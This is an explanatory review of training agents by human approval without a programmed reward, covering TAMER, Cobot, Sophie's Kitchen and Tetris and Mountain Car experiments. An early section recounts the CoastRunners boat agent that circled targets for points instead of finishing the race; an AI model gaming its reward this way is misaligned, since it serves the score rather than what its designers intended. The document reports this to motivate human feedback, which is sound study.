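# Teaching agents by human feedback without a reward function: what ordinary people can and cannot train

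## Training by approval instead of a programmed reward: the setting and the four claims

A human-shapable agent is a program or robot whose behaviour a person can change by judging what it does. The trainer watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval, commonly with two keys on a keyboard. This signal is evaluative feedback, which indicates how well the agent did but not what it should have done instead. The method comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from numerical rewards. The trainer's feedback replaces the formula that a programmer normally writes to score the agent's behaviour.

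In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) presented a framework of this kind called TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement") and listed four benefits they expected from it. The list is useful for judging later systems, including chatbots, as long as it is clear what each item claims. Understanding those claims requires some reinforcement learning vocabulary.

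### States, actions and rewards

A simple example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose battery lasts for one room. It stands in a slightly dusty hallway, and the kitchen beyond is full of crumbs. The robot's situation at any moment is its state, and here there are only two states, hallway and kitchen. In the hallway it has two possible actions, cleaning or driving to the kitchen. In the kitchen it can only clean. Cleaning either room drains the battery and ends the episode, which is one complete run of the task. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, so this robot has two possible policies.

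To tell the robot which is better, a programmer attaches numbers to what happens: 1 for cleaning the hallway, 3 for cleaning the kitchen, 0 for driving. These numbers are the environment reward. Code computes them, and no person has to look. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over the episode, with later rewards counting for less. How much less depends on the discount factor, written γ, a number from 0 to 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γᵗ times its face value, so the total that the agent tries to maximise is

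r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Cleaning the hallway is worth 1, and driving to the kitchen and cleaning it is worth 0 + 3γ. With γ = 0.9, the kitchen is worth 2.7, so the robot does better to drive there. With γ = 0.2, the kitchen is worth only 0.6, so the robot does better to stay where it is. The two policies tie at γ = 1/3. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the robot never has a reason to drive anywhere.

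Researchers call a problem of this form a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) writes it as a list of five items, ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩: the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, the reward function and the discount factor. In most tasks of interest, the agent doesn't know the probabilities or the rewards at first and has to learn both by trial and error. It also has to work out which earlier actions led to a reward, which is called the credit assignment problem. For example, the vacuum gets its 3 points when it cleans, but the decision that mattered was the earlier one to drive, which earned no points.

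### Taking the reward away

The reward numbers for the vacuum were easy to pick, but in other tasks a plausible reward can miss what its designer wanted. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a well-known case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, using the game's score as the reward. Players understand that the point is to finish the race quickly, but the score comes from hitting targets along the route. The experimenters assumed that a high score would go with a good race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles, knocking them over each time. It caught fire, rammed other boats, and never finished the course, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. More generally, DeepMind (2020) explained that designers add intermediate rewards because a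 reward at the finish line alone is hard to learn from, but these rewards can change which policy is best.

Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of evaluative feedback might have stopped the circling. They reported no test of this conjecture, but it is appealing because anyone who watches the boat for half a minute can tell, without a formula, that something has gone wrong.

Driving a car raises a different difficulty. A good driver balances many things, such as speed, comfort and distance to other cars, and Abbeel and Ng (2004) pointed out in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it may be hard to write down exactly how to trade them off. They therefore studied a decision process in which the agent is given no reward function, written MDP\R, where the backslash means "without" and R is the reward function. The states, actions and transition probabilities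 remain. Abbeel and Ng used an expert's demonstrations instead, from which their algorithm tries to recover a reward. Knox and Stone adopted the notation but replaced the missing reward function with a trainer's approval.

Without the rewards of 1, 3 and 0, the robot in the vacuum example can still drive and clean, but nothing makes one policy better than another. Suppose a person who wants a clean kitchen watches the robot and presses the approval key as it sets off down the hall. It has not picked up any crumbs yet, but she approves because she knows where the drive leads. Her judgement already takes the future into account, unlike an environment reward of 0 for driving. TAMER relies on this. Its agent learns to predict the trainer's judgement of each action and takes the action with the highest prediction, without adding up later rewards. Whether people actually judge actions this way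 is an empirical question, and much depends on the answer.

### Clickers, dogs and the word "shaping"

Knox and Stone called their method shaping, a term from the study of animal learning that they credit to B. F. Skinner. Shaping an animal means reinforcing successively better approximations of the desired behaviour. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) gives the example of teaching a dog to jump and touch a coloured circle on a wall. The owner first rewards the dog for approaching the wall, then keeps the larger rewards for touching the circle, and later for touching it higher up.

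Many dog trainers use a clicker, a small device whose sound they have paired with food. Smith and Davis (2008) list three accounts of what the click does. It may become rewarding in itself through the pairing, mark the exact behaviour that earned the food, or bridge the delay until the food arrives. Karen Pryor, a leading advocate of clicker training, says that dogs learn slowly without such a clear signal. Smith and Davis tested the method and found that it did not shorten the training of a simple task, although the behaviour persisted longer once the rewards stopped.

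In *Robotic clicker training* (2002), Kaplan, Oudeyer and colleagues implemented the method on an enhanced AIBO, Sony's four-legged robot, so that owners could teach it unusual tricks. Another group did something similar with a simulated dog. Knox and Stone observed that neither group measured its results against an explicit standard of performance, so it remained unclear how well the method would work on other tasks.

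"Shaping" also has a narrower meaning in reinforcement learning, where it usually refers to adding rewards to the environment reward to speed up learning, as with the targets in the boat race. A TAMER agent is not shaped in this sense, because it never receives an environment reward.

### Telling, showing and judging

A person who wants to pass on knowledge to an agent without programming it has other options, which require different things of the teacher. One is advice, where the teacher names an action to take whenever a certain condition holds ("if the battery is low, go home"). Advice carries a lot of information, but the teacher has to know the right action and be able to say when it applies. In 2009, teachers often had to give it in a scripting language because programs could not understand ordinary English outside narrow domains. Large language models have since removed much of that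 obstacle, but a trainer will still sometimes see that the agent did badly without being able to say why, a problem Knox and Stone also raised.

In teaching by demonstration, the teacher performs the task, often by remote control, while the agent records which action she takes in each state and learns to generalise from the record. This works well when the teacher is skilled and the controls are manageable. But a robot with dozens of joints may have no interface that a person could operate, and only an expert can demonstrate how to fly a simulated helicopter.

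To give evaluative feedback, a person only needs to be able to watch the behaviour, tell good from bad, and press a key. As Knox and colleagues point out, people who aren't experts can still be critics. Zhang and colleagues compare the trainer to a sports coach, who typically cannot perform at the athlete's level but whose comments still help the athlete. The trainer's own skill at the task therefore need not limit the agent's.

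The drawback is that each signal carries very little information. "Bad" rules out one action in one situation, but the agent still has to find a better one, which a demonstration would have supplied. The comparison with a coach also holds only when the trainer can recognise good performance. Many people can do that for a boat going in circles, but they may not be able to do it for every task they might want done.

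### The four expected benefits

The list in Knox and Stone runs, in slightly plainer words, as follows.

1. Shaping reduces the sample complexity of learning a "good" policy, which is to say that the agent needs less experience to get there.
2. An agent can learn without a coded evaluation function such as an environment reward.
3. Because the signals are so simple, lay users can teach an agent whichever policy they like best, and can switch to another if they change their minds.
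4. With a trainer's help, agents can master tasks too complex for agents that learn on their own.

Knox and Stone tested only the first three claims, using Tetris and Mountain Car, in which a simulated car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They left tasks that autonomous learners cannot learn to future work. Tetris was not such a task, because other programs had already learned, over thousands of games, to play it far better than any TAMER agent did.

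The benefits they did test are also narrower in the experiments than on the list. "Good" in the claim about experience means acceptable early on, and the researchers themselves concluded that well-tuned autonomous agents eventually reach a higher peak performance. The agents did learn without a coded reward, but the experimenters still ran one in the background to measure success. On their project page, *The Interactive Shaping Problem*, the researchers explain that they want agents that people can shape to perform any task, but restrict themselves to tasks with a predefined measure of performance so that they can evaluate the results.

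This restriction matters most for the claim about lay users. The experimenters told the trainers what the environment reward was and instructed them to train for the highest total. So the trainers showed that they could teach a policy that someone else had defined as good. The experiments did not directly test whether they could teach a policy they preferred themselves, or switch to a new one halfway.

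### Three costs that "sample complexity" can blur

Sample complexity is the number of actions, games or trials an agent needs to reach a given level of performance. Knox and colleagues explain that researchers care about it more than computing time because processors keep getting faster, but a robot that acts ten times a second needs almost seventeen minutes to gather ten thousand samples, however fast its processor is. A robotic car also cannot have a thousand attempts at learning to drive on mountain roads.

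Training by a person also requires signals from the trainer and minutes of her time. Suppose an agent acts ten times a second for ten minutes, taking 6,000 actions, while a trainer watches and gives 60 signals by pressing a key. If the same simulation runs at half speed so that she can judge more carefully, the agent still takes 6,000 actions, but her time doubles. If she instead presses twice as often at the original speed, only the number of signals changes. The claim that shaping reduces sample complexity is about the number of actions, not the number of signals or the trainer's time.

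Fewer signals do not always mean less work. In comparison feedback, a person picks the better of two pieces of behaviour. This requires far fewer judgements than rating single actions, but Zhang and colleagues caution that watching both and deciding between them may take more time or mental effort. Trainers in the Tetris experiment also had two practice runs before the run that Knox and Stone reported, so the published figures leave out the games and minutes they spent learning to train.

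Whether it matters more to save the agent's experience or the trainer's time depends on the task. For a car on a public road, limiting the agent's experience matters much more than saving an hour of a person's attention. In a simulated game, the trainer's time matters more, because a program can play hundreds of games overnight unattended, while human training needs a person for every minute. Knox and Stone motivated their work with driving and financial investment but tested it on two simulations. They measured a real saving in experience, but in a setting where experience is easiest to get.

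### What engineers still specify

Even without a coded reward, a lay trainer relies on choices the researchers have already made. Before anyone trained the Tetris agent, Knox and Stone had defined an action as the final placement of a piece, not each small movement on the way down. They had also chosen the features, which are the numerical descriptions of the board from which the agent predicts approval. In Mountain Car, where the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, they had decided to spread the feedback from each key press evenly over what the agent did between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier. They also supplied the learning rule and the two-key interface, and the software determined when an episode began and ended.

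The firmest limit comes from the features, because a trainer can teach a TAMER agent any behaviour that its model can represent, but no others. If the vacuum's only feature is which room it is in, an owner who presses the disapproval key to keep it away from the cat's bowl will teach it to avoid the whole kitchen. Abbeel and Ng's method similarly depends on features, since it assumes that the expert's hidden reward is a weighted sum of known ones. In both cases, an engineer chooses the features beforehand, which limits the preferences a person can convey.

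## Cobot and Sophie's Kitchen: how ordinary people use a reward button

Before TAMER, two research groups let people reward an agent and fed those rewards into standard reinforcement learning, as though a program had computed them. Cobot operated in an online chat world and learned from anyone in the room. Sophie was a virtual robot cook that paid participants trained one at a time. As Knox and colleagues point out, neither agent had a model of its trainers, whereas TAMER learns to predict their judgements. The logs from both experiments show how people use a reward button when nobody has explained how the algorithm uses it.

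### A character in a chat room

LambdaMOO is a text-based virtual world that Pavel Curtis founded at Xerox PARC in 1990. Its users move between the rooms of a mansion, talk to whoever is present and act through typed verbs such as "hug" or "comfort", many of which users have programmed. Cobot was a program that logged in like any other user. From September 1999 it spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public room that usually held five to twenty people.

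At first Cobot only responded to others. It counted who did what to whom, and users could ask it, for example, who acted most like them. It also chatted by picking sentences that shared words with what the user had typed, drawn from documents such as the script of *Planet of the Apes*. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) reports that users directed about three of every 1,000 events in the room at Cobot before it offered these statistics, and more than 50 afterwards. Many of its trainers therefore already knew Cobot when the reward experiment began.

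On 10 May 2000 the researchers let Cobot act unprompted and learn from the reactions. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, start a topic in one of four ways (all about sports or politics), comment on the mood of the room, or introduce two people it had not yet seen interact. The other two were versions of the "roll call", a LambdaMOO word game in which someone announces a sentiment, such as being tired of a news story, and everyone who shares it joins in.

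Anyone could respond to Cobot with the verbs "reward" and "punish". Cobot also treated a hug as a weaker reward and a spank as a weaker punishment, because users had been hugging and spanking it long before it could learn from them. The algorithm assigned each signal to the most recent of the nine actions and passed some of the credit back to earlier ones. Users sometimes rewarded Cobot for a witty reply, which was outside the experiment, and the credit went instead to whatever it had last done unprompted.

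The researchers trained a separate policy for each user, and Cobot acted on a mixture of the policies of the users present. This kept one enthusiastic trainer from determining how Cobot treated everyone. It also sped up learning, which mattered because users gave feedback fewer than 700 times a month and the researchers expected them to lose interest if they saw no effect.

### What Cobot learned from 254 people

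In *Cobot* (2001), Isbell, Shelton and colleagues reported on the agent's first five months. Cobot had taken 63,123 unprompted actions, and 254 users had rewarded or punished 3,171 of them, about one in twenty. Of these users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, and only 15 did so 50 times or more. One, whom the researchers call User M, gave it 594 times.

For most users, the learned policy stayed close to choosing all nine actions equally often. These users had given too little feedback to reveal a strong preference, and may not have had one. User M clearly preferred roll calls, and Cobot's policy for M chose them with probability 0.99. User S, who gave feedback 69 times, preferred comments on the mood of the room. Cobot's policy for S chose these with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 under random choice. Cobot's behaviour shifted towards these preferences when either user was in the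 room, and became more even again when they left.

A few preferences depended on circumstances. User O seemed to dislike roll calls especially when there had been several already or when Cobot was repeating itself. User P followed Cobot to its home, where it was usually alone, and trained it to behave differently there. Cobot could pick up these distinctions because engineers had given it features for the current room and for recent roll calls. They had also chosen the nine actions and the strength of a hug. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000) explain in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* that, before the launch, they used a private room with a few friendly users to tune the learning algorithm and the frequency of Cobot's remarks.

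The experiment bears on Knox and Stone's claim that lay users can teach whichever policy they like best. TAMER's trainers worked towards a score that the experimenters had set, whereas the preference for roll calls was User M's own. Still, the clear successes come from a handful of people, in a population that Isbell and colleagues call "technically savvy". The researchers measured success by comparing each learned policy with the rewards that the same user had given. For Users M and S, the two rankings of the nine actions agreed almost perfectly, so the algorithm had fitted the signals. The researchers report no survey of whether M still enjoyed the roll calls after five months. They counted the trainers' signals but did not measure their time.

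### When satisfied users fall silent

Cobot's average reward fell, although a rise is the usual sign that reinforcement learning is working. Isbell and colleagues give two reasons why the fall need not mean that Cobot was getting worse. First, LambdaMOO's users value novelty, so their tastes drift, and a feature that delights them at first may later irritate them. Second, even users whose preferences stayed the same gave less feedback once Cobot behaved as they wished, because they saw no need to keep rewarding it for getting things right or to punish an occasional mistake. The main evidence for the second reason comes from Users M and S, who gave feedback less often even though Cobot had learned policies that matched their preferences.

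Fading feedback is a problem for an agent that scores an unrewarded action as zero. Suppose a user gives 1 point for each of the first ten roll calls and then, satisfied, doesn't respond to the next thirty. The average reward for a roll call drops from 1 to 0.25. The numbers would be the same if she had become bored after the tenth, and in that case the agent should try something else.

We can't tell from Cobot's logs which of these happened. Users M and S may have been content, or tired of roll calls and commentary, or just tired of training. The policies Cobot learned for them match their rewards, but that doesn't help much, because Cobot learned the policies from those same rewards. The researchers' more cautious conclusion, that average reward is a poor measure of success with human trainers, holds either way, because contentment and boredom can produce the same decline in reward.

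### Teaching a virtual cook

Unlike Cobot's users, the people studied in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) had a common goal, which was to teach an agent called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie's kitchen contains flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. The agent has to put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, transfer the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven. It can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object. Even this small kitchen has about 10,000 states.

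Sophie learns by Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the total discounted reward that will follow each action in each state. After each action, it moves the estimate for that action part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. In this experiment, it moved the estimate 30 percent of the way each time and used a discount factor of 0.75. Sophie took the action with the highest estimate and chose at random when several were nearly tied.

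Trainers used the mouse to send rewards from −1 to 1 while Sophie worked. Dragging up turned a bar green for a positive reward, and dragging down turned it red for a negative one. Trainers could also click on an object to tell Sophie that the reward was about that object. The algorithm ignored this information, because the researchers had added the option only to find out what people were trying to communicate. When Sophie did something disastrous, such as putting the eggs in the oven, the program itself gave a reward of −1 and restarted the task.

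Eighteen people took part. They rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, so they were not all complete novices. They trained Sophie for as long as they thought necessary, then earned between $5 and $10 depending on how much of the cake it could make by itself. Thomaz and colleagues report that 13 people finished the whole task, one failed, and a software error interrupted the other four. They do not report how long the sessions lasted or how many actions Sophie took, so the study is good evidence that people could teach the task but does not show that they could do so quickly.

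### Rewards for what comes next

The instructions described the messages as feedback, but many participants used them as hints. To measure this, the researchers looked at moments when Sophie was facing the shelf and the bowl or tray on it was still empty. Sophie had not yet done anything with the object that deserved praise, so they interpreted a reward for it as a request to use it next. Fifteen of the 18 participants gave such anticipatory rewards. Eight gave fewer than half of their object-specific rewards to the object Sophie had last used. In interviews, many said they had been trying to point out the right object.

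Q-learning can't interpret a hint. Suppose all of Sophie's estimates are zero and it has just put the flour back on the shelf, a useless action. The trainer clicks on the empty bowl and sends a reward of 1 to mean "take this". The algorithm credits the last action, so the estimate for putting the flour back rises from 0 to 0.3, while the estimate for picking up the bowl stays at 0. The next time Sophie is in the same position with the flour, it will put the flour back again.

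Sophie's trainers were rewarding an action that had not started, whereas the vacuum owner who approves as her robot sets off for the kitchen is judging an action already under way, with its consequences in mind. A learner that treats approval as a judgement of recent behaviour can make good use of the owner's signal, but it will attach the hint from Sophie's trainers to the wrong action.

It's less clear how common such hints are with a simpler interface, since clickable objects encourage people to point. Some participants said they didn't understand what the object rewards meant, and many tried them early on and stopped when they noticed no effect. With only two keys, a trainer might give fewer hints, or she might give just as many but the key presses wouldn't show what she meant.

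### Praise as encouragement

On average, 69.8 percent of a participant's rewards were positive. Sophie's progress can't explain this, because most participants already gave more praise than criticism in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was behaving correctly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have been encouraging Sophie as they would a pupil, and several participants said they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. Another possibility is that people stopped criticizing Sophie because they thought it was ignoring them, since a Q-learning agent doesn't visibly react to a negative reward.

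The two explanations call for different remedies. If people want to encourage the agent, giving them a separate way to do so would keep encouragement out of the reward. If they think the agent isn't listening, it should respond visibly, for example by undoing its last action after criticism. The researchers planned to test both remedies. A standard learner treats encouragement as reward for whatever the agent has just done, and a surplus of praise can change which policy earns the highest total reward.

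The number of rewards participants gave per action also rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected a decline based on Cobot. It averaged 0.77 over the whole session. People said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping. They often couldn't tell at first, because the results of Q-learning tend to show only when the agent starts the task again. This pattern doesn't suit the algorithm, which benefits more from rewards early in training.

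Cobot, by comparison, received feedback on about one action in twenty. Sophie's participants came to train an agent, earned more if it did well, and could leave when they thought it was ready. Cobot's users mostly came to talk to each other, and Cobot stayed in the room whether or not it had learned their preferences. Feedback probably fades most when training is a side activity and the agent remains in use afterwards, as with most products that people might train at home.

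### A separate button for guidance

People in both experiments managed to teach something, but they did not use the reward signal the way a standard learner assumes. Their silence could mean approval, their praise could be encouragement, and their rewards could refer to a future action. Sophie's instructions called the messages feedback, but that did not prevent this. The alternative is to change the agent, as TAMER does by treating the signal differently and as Sophie's designers did by giving people another way to communicate.

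Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) proposed three changes to the learner: a channel for guidance, behaviour that reveals what the agent is unsure about, and a response to errors. In the new version of the game, trainers still gave feedback with the left mouse button, but they could also use the right button to direct Sophie's attention to an object. If they did so before Sophie acted, the algorithm tried to choose an action involving that object. A hint about the bowl now affected Sophie's next action instead of counting as a reward for the last one.

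*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2006), which shares its main title with the first study, tested the guidance channel with a second set of users and found significant improvements on several measures of learning. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, Breazeal and colleagues, 2006) extended the work to follow-up studies with 200 people, and guidance again improved learning. Making the agent's state easier to read changed how people taught it, which helped it learn. The agent also learned more efficiently when it interpreted praise and criticism asymmetrically.

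Some of the benefit of guidance may come from the extra information, since pointing at the bowl rules out most of the wrong actions. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) cites evidence that guidance is the most natural way for people to help such an agent, and the one that most reduces the experience it needs. But the survey adds that guidance assumes the person knows at least one nearly optimal way to do the task, and that the agent needs a model of its environment to work out how to reach the object. Most people know roughly how to bake a cake, but a trainer who can judge a task without being able to do it may not know where to point.

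## TAMER in Tetris and Mountain Car: the experiment behind the claims

TAMER replaces the standard learning rule behind Cobot and Sophie with a model of the trainer's judgements. Knox and Stone introduced the method in *TAMER* (2008) and tested it on Tetris. Their 2009 paper, which lists the four expected benefits, added Mountain Car and a way to handle tasks where the agent acts faster than a person can respond.

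### Predicting the trainer's judgement

TAMER assumes that the trainer has an opinion of every action in every state. Knox and Stone write this opinion as a function H(s, a), where s is the state and a is the action. The agent has no access to the function itself, only to the trainer's key presses, from which it builds an estimate written Ĥ(s, a). This estimate is its feedback model. At each time step, the agent does the following:

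1. It adds up the feedback, h, that the trainer has given since the last step.
2. If h is not zero, it compares h with the feedback it had predicted and adjusts the model to reduce the error. If h is zero, it leaves the model unchanged.
3. It predicts the feedback for every action available in the current state.
4. It takes the action with the highest prediction.

In both experiments, the model was a weighted sum of features. After each signal, the agent changes every weight w by the rule

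new w = old w + α × (h − predicted h) × f

where f is the value of that feature for the action the trainer judged, and α, the step size, sets how large each correction is.

Suppose a Tetris agent describes a placement by only two features, the number of holes it creates (empty cells with a block somewhere above them) and the number of rows it adds to the tallest column. Both weights start at zero, so the agent picks at random. It places a piece that creates two holes and raises the tallest column by one row, and the trainer presses the disapproval key once, so h = −1. The agent had predicted 0, so the error is −1. With α = 0.1, the weight for holes falls to −0.2 and the weight for height to −0.1. For the next piece, the agent can either create one hole, with a predicted feedback of −0.2, or raise the tallest column by one row, with a prediction of −0.1, so it chooses the second. A single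 key press has changed how the agent ranks every placement that creates holes, including on boards it has never seen. The method would be hopeless in Tetris without this kind of generalisation, because a board of 200 cells has more than 2²⁰⁰ states.

The agent skips the update when the trainer is silent, since she may have looked away or may be satisfied. This avoids the problem fading feedback causes for an agent that counts silence as zero, but it also means the trainer can't withdraw her approval by staying silent. If she tires of an action she used to reward, she has to press the disapproval key.

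Always taking the action with the highest prediction would be risky for most learning agents, which need to try other actions now and then to find out whether they are better. In TAMER, the trainer's feedback makes the agent try them. If the action with the highest prediction is a bad one, the trainer keeps disapproving until its prediction drops below that of another action, and the agent switches. But the trainer has to know that a better action exists, and Knox and Stone acknowledge that an agent needs another way of choosing if there are actions the trainer isn't aware of or can't evaluate.

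### A label instead of a reward

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that come with the right answer, such as photographs labelled "cat" or "dog". An environment reward is not a label of this kind, because the agent still has to work out which of its actions earned it. A trainer's signal can serve as one if, like the approval of the vacuum's owner, it already takes the action's long-term consequences into account. The agent can then fit its model to the signal directly. It doesn't need to add up later signals, so TAMER's discount factor is 0. (Agents that do add up future approval have problems of their own.)

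Turning Sarsa(λ) into TAMER takes only a small change to the code. Sarsa(λ) is a standard algorithm that, like Sophie's Q-learning, estimates the total future reward of each action. On a supplementary web page, Knox and Stone tell the programmer to set the discount factor to 0, replace the reward with the trainer's signal, skip the update when there is no signal, make the agent always take its highest-rated action, and remove the mechanism that passes credit back to earlier actions. They also suggest considering a step size of 0.01 or less.

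With such small steps and so few signals, the predictions may never reach the values the trainer would actually give. That does no harm as long as they put the actions in the right order:

Ĥ(s, a₁) > Ĥ(s, a₂) exactly when H(s, a₁) > H(s, a₂)

If the trainer would give 3 points to one placement and 1 to another, an agent that predicts 0.03 and 0.01 still chooses the first.

A label can also go out of date. Knox and colleagues conjecture that people raise their standards as an agent improves, so an action praised in the first minute may get no praise in the tenth. They therefore recommend learning rules that let new feedback override old feedback, as the update above does. They had not tested the conjecture, and their evidence was the decline in feedback to Cobot, which boredom or contentment could also explain.

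### Dividing one key press among several actions

A Tetris agent places less than one piece per second, so the trainer can judge a placement while the next piece is falling. The car in Mountain Car acts about every 150 milliseconds. By the time the trainer sees something she likes and presses a key, the car has taken several more actions.

Knox and Stone assume that each press refers to a single action. Since the agent can't tell which one, it gives each recent action a share of the credit equal to the probability that the trainer meant it. In Mountain Car, they spread the credit evenly over the period from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before the press, and each action's share is the fraction of this 400-millisecond window that it fills. If the press arrives just as a time step ends, the four latest actions receive the following shares.

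| When the action took place | Time inside the window | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 150 ms before the press | 0 ms | 0 |
| 150 to 300 ms before | 100 ms | 0.25 |
| 300 to 450 ms before | 150 ms | 0.375 |
| 450 to 600 ms before | 150 ms | 0.375 |

The agent multiplies the features of each action by its credit, adds the results, and makes one update as if this blend were the action the trainer had judged. Suppose the car accelerated left during the two older steps and right during the two newer ones, and the trainer presses the approval key. Accelerating left gets 0.75 of the credit and accelerating right gets 0.25. If she meant to praise the change of direction, most of her approval goes to the wrong action. Such errors should partly cancel out over many presses, but not if she is always slow. If she takes 0.7 seconds to respond, the action she has in mind gets no credit.

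A flat window only roughly approximates human reaction times. Knox and colleagues had proposed a curve that rises quickly after about 0.3 seconds and then tails off, based on a psychological study of how long people take to search a display and press a button. They also suggested adjusting the curve to each trainer's measured reaction time, but the Mountain Car experiment used the simpler flat window.

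Either version assumes that the press comes after the action, although most of Sophie's trainers had also rewarded actions they wanted to see next. To avoid this, Knox and Stone instructed Tetris trainers to wait until a piece had landed, and Mountain Car trainers not to reward an action before it occurred. Knox and colleagues expected an agent that could use both kinds of feedback to perform better, but saw no obvious way to divide the credit between past and future actions.

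### Nine people teach Tetris

In Tetris, shapes made of four blocks fall one at a time onto a board ten cells wide and twenty high. When a row is filled, it disappears and everything above it moves down. The game ends when the stack reaches the top. The usual measure of skill is the number of filled rows, or lines, cleared per game.

The program already handled much of the task before the trainers arrived. A subroutine listed the possible final placements for the agent, and the program worked out the board that would result from each. The agent described the change in the board with 22 features, including the height of each column, the height differences between neighbouring columns and the number of holes. Knox and Stone took these features from earlier work on Tetris. Because the features already singled out holes and uneven columns, the agent only had to learn how much the trainer minded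 them.

Five of the nine trainers knew artificial intelligence well, and four had no background in computer science. Nobody told the trainers how the agent learned or which features it used. According to the instructions for the group without a technical background, which Knox and Stone later published, practice would take about ten minutes and the real run about fifteen. Trainers could press a key several times to strengthen their feedback, and could change the speed of the game. Between two practice periods, they were advised to punish anything related to a habit they disliked in the agent. If it failed to do something they wanted, they should be sparing with praise until it did, and then reward it heavily.

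By the third game of the real run, the agents cleared 65.89 lines on average. Feedback increased up to that game and then fell sharply. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make the agent any better. In later games, most agents were therefore playing with a fixed policy, and their scores varied with the pieces they happened to get. In one game an agent cleared 809 lines, which alone adds about 90 lines to the average of nine trainers.

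Knox and Stone compared these results with published figures for programs that learned from the game's own score.

| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Lines per game at peak | Games needed to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
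| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER did lead early, but by less than the table suggests. Knox and Stone note that policy iteration started with weights a programmer had set by hand, which already cleared about 30 lines per game. They also mention that the developers of the relational method rejected a version that cleared about 42 lines in its third game because it lost its skill by the fifth and never recovered. TAMER's 66 lines are roughly one and a half to two times these figures, and it reached them without hand-set weights. Knox and Stone add that TAMER clearly does not lose its skill, but they base this on training done by one of them. Most of the nine trainers had stopped too early to show whether it does.

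Counting games also exaggerates how much less experience TAMER needed, because good players' games last longer. Each line has ten cells and each piece fills four, so clearing 66 lines takes about 165 pieces. A program that clears no lines can place at most 50 before the board is full. If all three TAMER games had been as long as the third, the agent would have placed up to about 650 pieces, while a program that had learned nothing would place at most 5,000 in a hundred games. TAMER still needed much less experience by this measure, but the difference is closer to tenfold than thirtyfold.

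### Why the agents stopped at 66 lines

The best program in the comparison eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines as the TAMER agents. It used policy search, which tests a set of weights over many games and keeps adjusting them to raise the score, without estimating how good each action is. Some policy-search programs used the same kind of features and weighted sum as TAMER, so those features were good enough to clear far more than 66 lines.

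Knox and Stone offer two possible explanations, which they present as informal conclusions and don't test. Making a small correction of fixed size after every signal may be a poor way to find good weights in Tetris, where other algorithms that learn step by step have also struggled. Alternatively, a weighted sum may rank placements well enough for excellent play but be unable to match the trainer's feedback, which is harder. The trainers' decision to stop may also have contributed. Knox and colleagues observed that people usually consider a range of policies good enough, and that this range may widen when they get bored.

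Later work showed that people using two keys could train agents to clear more than 66 lines per game. *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping* (Knox and Stone, 2010) describes a conference demonstration in which audience members could train an agent with a handheld remote. It reports that an improved algorithm played "anecdotally five to ten times" as well as the earlier one. *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015) provides measurements. Li and colleagues recruited 70 people online from more than ten countries, at least eight of whom could not program, and analysed results from the 51 who trained an agent and followed the procedure. Participants could train as often as they liked for a week. In the group of 16 that used the ordinary TAMER interface, the finished agents cleared an average of 926.5 lines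 per game, about fourteen times the earlier figure.

Engineers also contributed to this improvement. The agent now had 46 features, including measures of deep, narrow gaps and the squares of the basic features, which let the model treat one very tall column as much worse than several slightly tall ones. The features, the participants and the time allowed all differed from the first experiment, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The extra time alone probably explains little, since almost all the improvement came within the first 600 placements.

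Li and colleagues mainly studied what the agent should show its trainer. A second group saw a bar chart of the lines cleared in each game, and a third saw a chart of the agent's uncertainty, which was high when it had received little feedback in similar situations. Both groups trained for longer and gave more feedback than the ordinary group. The uncertainty group gave the most feedback, but its agents cleared only 645.1 lines on average, compared with 1,241.8 for the group that saw the lines cleared. With so few participants, neither average differed significantly from the ordinary group's.

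To explain why more feedback might lead to worse play, the researchers took the training records of the ordinary group and added random praise or criticism to a quarter of the placements that trainers had left unjudged. The resulting agents performed about as poorly as those in the uncertainty group. This fits the idea that some people pressed keys just to lower the uncertainty bar. It also shows that TAMER needs trainers to give no feedback when they have no opinion, since the agent treats every key press as a judgement.

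### Nineteen people teach Mountain Car

The car in Mountain Car starts near the bottom of a valley and can accelerate left, accelerate right or do neither. Its state is its position and velocity. The environment reward is −1 for every time step before the car reaches the goal, so a faster climb means a higher total. The agent's features divided the possible positions and velocities into overlapping regions, which let feedback about one situation carry over to similar ones.

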